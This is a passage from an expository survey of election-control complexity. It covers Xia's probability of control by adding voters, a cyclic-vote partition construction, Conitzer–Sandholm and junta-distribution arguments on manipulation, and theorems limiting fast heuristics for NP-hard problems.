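The Θ means the true value lies between two constant multiples of this expression once n is large. So each additional voter, up to about √n, adds roughly the same amount to the chair's chances. The formula covers only what Xia calls effective control, where p was not already winning. Without that condition, the probability stays above some constant even when B is 0.

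We can see where √n comes from in an election with two candidates, although the theorem itself is for three or more. If every voter tosses a fair coin, the gap between the candidates is typically about √n votes. The chair succeeds if p is behind or level by fewer than B votes, and this is a narrow part of the range when B is small. The exact probabilities, for a chair who adds B supporters of p, are roughly:

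| Voters | B = 1 | B = 10 | B = 100 | B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 4% | 34% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.4% | 4% | 34% |

The figures stop at about 50% because p wins the other half of the elections without help. Adding 1,000 voters to the larger electorate, an increase of 0.1%, is enough to change the winner in about a third of all elections.

These numbers depend heavily on the race being close. Suppose each of a million voters supports p with probability 49%. On average, p then loses by 20,000 votes, give or take about 1,000. A chair who adds 10,000 supporters has around a 10⁻²³ chance of success, while one who adds 25,000 almost always succeeds. Xia's general theorem covers this case. It shows that when the expected result is clear, the chance of success is exponentially small until the chair can move a fixed share of the electorate. In such elections, the risk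 to p's opponents depends on how many voters the chair can reach, and the complexity of the control problem hardly matters.

The model also has a version with contamination, in which a second adversary may rewrite a fixed share of the ballots after they are drawn. The probability of control then no longer falls with n, but this is little evidence of the chair's own power. Rewriting 1% of a million ballots changes 10,000 votes, which can be enough to produce the result the chair wants.

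The formula is not a reliable forecast for a real chair. Xia's version of control by adding voters lets the chair add any ballots, but a real chair must choose from a pool that may not contain the right voters, so the upper bound still holds but the lower bound may not. The constants are also unknown, and Xia warns that they may be exponentially large in the number of candidates.

The theorem also fixes the number of candidates, which makes voter control solvable in polynomial time, so it is not evidence that NP-hardness fails to protect elections.

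### A partition that works without seeing the votes

*Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections* (De Santis, Di Crescenzo and Mustaro, 2026) shows that, in its model of control by partition of candidates, the chair almost always succeeds in a large electorate without knowing any of the ballots. The model uses the run-off version of partition, in which both groups of candidates hold a first round. That round uses plurality, and a tie at any stage voids the election.

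The votes are cyclic. The candidates stand in a circle, and each voter picks a random favourite and ranks the rest in clockwise order from there. With ten candidates, a voter who starts at 9 ranks 9 > 10 > 1 > 2 and so on up to 8. Suppose the chair wants candidate 1 to win, and splits the candidates like this:

| Group | Expected first-round shares |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | candidate 1: 30%; candidate 2: 10%; the others: 20% each |
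| 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | candidate 3: 30%; candidate 10: 10%; the others: 20% each |

Candidate 1 gets the votes of 9's and 10's supporters, because 9 and 10 are both in the other group and 1 comes next on those ballots. Candidate 3 gets the votes of 1's and 2's supporters in the same way. In the final, only voters whose ballots start with 2 or 3 prefer 3 to 1, so candidate 1 can expect to win by 80% to 20%.

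A longer block of rivals just before candidate 1 would make the first round safer for candidate 1. But the split must also include an equally long block starting with candidate 1, which gives the other finalist more votes in the final. De Santis and colleagues show that the best length approaches one fifth of the candidates. The chair can do the same for any candidate by rotating the split. With 51 voters and 30 candidates, the probability that each of the 30 could have won under the right split is above 91%, and it tends to 1 as the number of voters grows.

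This theorem covers both how often control is possible and how easy it is to find, since the chair has the plan in advance and needs no search. This kind of control is NP-hard under plurality when votes are unrestricted. However, De Santis and colleagues chose the votes to make the chair as powerful as possible, and they say the votes are not a realistic model of an electorate. The result proves that a problem can be hard in the worst case and trivial on some large family of elections, but it gives no reason to think that real elections belong to such a family.

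### Early arguments that manipulation is usually easy to find

In 2006 Conitzer and Sandholm argued that no reasonable voting rule can be hard to manipulate in most elections. Their result concerns finding, and only for manipulation. Rothe and Schend describe the two conditions under which it holds:

- Only two candidates, a and b, can win, depending on how the manipulators vote.
- If b can win at all, then a does not win when every manipulator ranks b first and a last.

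The second condition holds for most common rules, and the two conditions together make manipulation easy. The manipulators first work out which candidate, a, wins if they vote arbitrarily. Then, for every other candidate b, they check who wins if they rank b first and a last. If b can win at all, b wins with this ranking, because a loses and no other candidate can win. With m candidates, this takes m counts of the votes.

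The first condition is more open to dispute. Conitzer and Sandholm supported it with experiments on elections with three to five candidates. Most of the manipulable elections satisfied both conditions, but few did under single transferable vote with five candidates.

The argument does not carry over to control. It works because manipulators can all cast whichever ballot is best for b. A chair has to take the ballots in the pool as they are, and there may be no best one, as in the Set Cover elections.

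Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) took a different route. They proposed to test algorithms on probability distributions that deliberately favour hard elections, which they called junta distributions. If an algorithm does well even there, they reasoned, it should do well on any typical distribution. A junta distribution must meet three basic conditions:

- The problem stays NP-hard when restricted to inputs that have a positive probability.
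- The probability that the answer is "yes" is not too close to 0 or 1.
- Every input has either probability zero or at least 2^(−p(n)) for some polynomial p, where n is the input length.

Two more conditions apply only to manipulation. One of them requires the distribution to treat all of p's rivals alike.

For Borda, veto and many other scoring rules, Procaccia and Rosenschein found a junta distribution on which a simple greedy method solves weighted manipulation with a small probability of error. The manipulators vote one at a time, and each ranks p, the candidate they want to win, first and then the rivals from the lowest current score to the highest. In this distribution, every honest voter ranks p last.

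The basic conditions are too easy to meet. Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra, Rothe and Spakowski showed in *Generalized Juntas and NP-Hard Sets* (2009) that a great many NP-hard problems count as easy under them, including a suitable encoding of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true.

For example, a distribution could pick one obviously satisfiable formula half the time, one obviously unsatisfiable formula almost half the time, and each of the other formulas with the same tiny probability. Every hard formula then has a positive probability, so the distribution meets the three conditions. But a program that handles only the two obvious formulas is almost always right.

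This removes the reason for thinking that success on one junta distribution predicts success elsewhere. The result about the greedy method still stands, because it is a theorem about a particular distribution. Rothe and Schend report that the 2009 paper still described the approach as worth refining for manipulation.

A method that is usually right is not necessarily fast on average. Suppose a heuristic solves 999 elections out of 1,000 in a second each, and exhaustive search takes 300 years on the remaining one. The average time is then about four months per election, which a complexity theorist would consider bad. The heuristic would still be useful to a chair with one election to rig, because it would very likely solve that election in a second.

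### Limits on fast heuristics

There are also theorems on the other side, about how good a fast heuristic can be. These apply to every NP-hard problem, so unlike most of the results above they cover control as well. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, trace the central one to work by Ogiwara and Watanabe published in 1991:

If a polynomial-time algorithm for some NP-hard problem gives the wrong answer on at most p(n) inputs of each length n, for some polynomial p, then P = NP.

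The proof uses the list of inputs on which the algorithm errs. With access to this list, one could solve the problem exactly by running the algorithm and reversing its answer for inputs on the list. The NP-hard problem therefore reduces to a list with only polynomially many entries of each length. Ogiwara and Watanabe proved that an NP-hard problem can reduce to such a list in this way only if P = NP.

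Later results allow more errors, with less drastic consequences:

| Errors on inputs of length n | What would follow |
|---|---|
| at most a fixed power of n | P = NP |
| at most n^((log n)^c) for some constant c | every problem in NP has an algorithm with a running time of this form, and EXP = NEXP, the counterpart of P = NP for exponential time |
| fewer than 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0, once n is large | the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on P and NP, collapses to a low level |

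Most theorists expect none of this to be true. The limits also apply to programs that answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", if each "don't know" counts as an error.

If a voting rule's winner is easy to compute, a program for a control problem can avoid wrong "yes" answers by counting the votes under any plan it finds. Its only errors are then failures to find a plan that exists. So unless P = NP, every such program that runs in polynomial time makes this error on more than polynomially many inputs when the control problem is NP-hard, meaning that for any polynomial p, there are infinitely many lengths n at which it misses a plan on more than p(n) inputs.

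That gives very little protection because the number of possible inputs is so large. There are about 10^301,030 inputs of length n = 1,000,000 bits. A heuristic could fail on 10^301 of them, far more than n³ = 10^18, and its error rate would still be only 10^−300,729.

Hemaspaandra and Williams use a trick called padding to show that NP-hard problems with so few hard inputs exist. For example, any NP-hard problem can be changed so that each instance must end in extra ones, numbering the square of its original length. A 100-bit instance then carries 10,000 ones. Of the 2^10,100 strings of this total length, at most 2^100 have the required form, so a program that always answers "no" is wrong on a vanishing share of the inputs. The padded problem is still NP-hard, because adding the ones takes only polynomial time. Faliszewski and colleagues take this as a warning that the share of easy inputs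 is a poor measure of how hard a problem is, since a trivial change of format can turn a problem from often hard to almost never hard.

The theorem also counts all inputs of the same length equally, although some elections occur more often than others. The share of inputs on which a heuristic fails therefore doesn't determine how often it fails in practice. Whether that share is large or tiny, those inputs could include all of the elections the chair actually faces or none of them.

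In satisfiability, solvers' performance in practice can differ greatly from what such counts suggest. Hemaspaandra and Williams note that modern solvers need exponential time on random formulas of a standard kind, yet routinely solve large formulas from industry, including some used to help validate Intel's Core i7 processor. They tentatively suggest that this is because industrial formulas describe designs with many repeated parts, so a short description can generate the whole formula. This explanation is incomplete, because some formulas with short descriptions are very hard for the same solvers.

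For satisfiability, then, random inputs are hard and practical ones are easy. Nobody has proved a comparable result for control, either that it is hard or that it is easy. A theorem that a control problem is hard on average, for some plausible distribution of votes, would be much better evidence of protection than NP-hardness. Faliszewski and colleagues called proving such a theorem a "long-term and difficult goal" for research on election problems, and added that nobody had shown it to be impossible.
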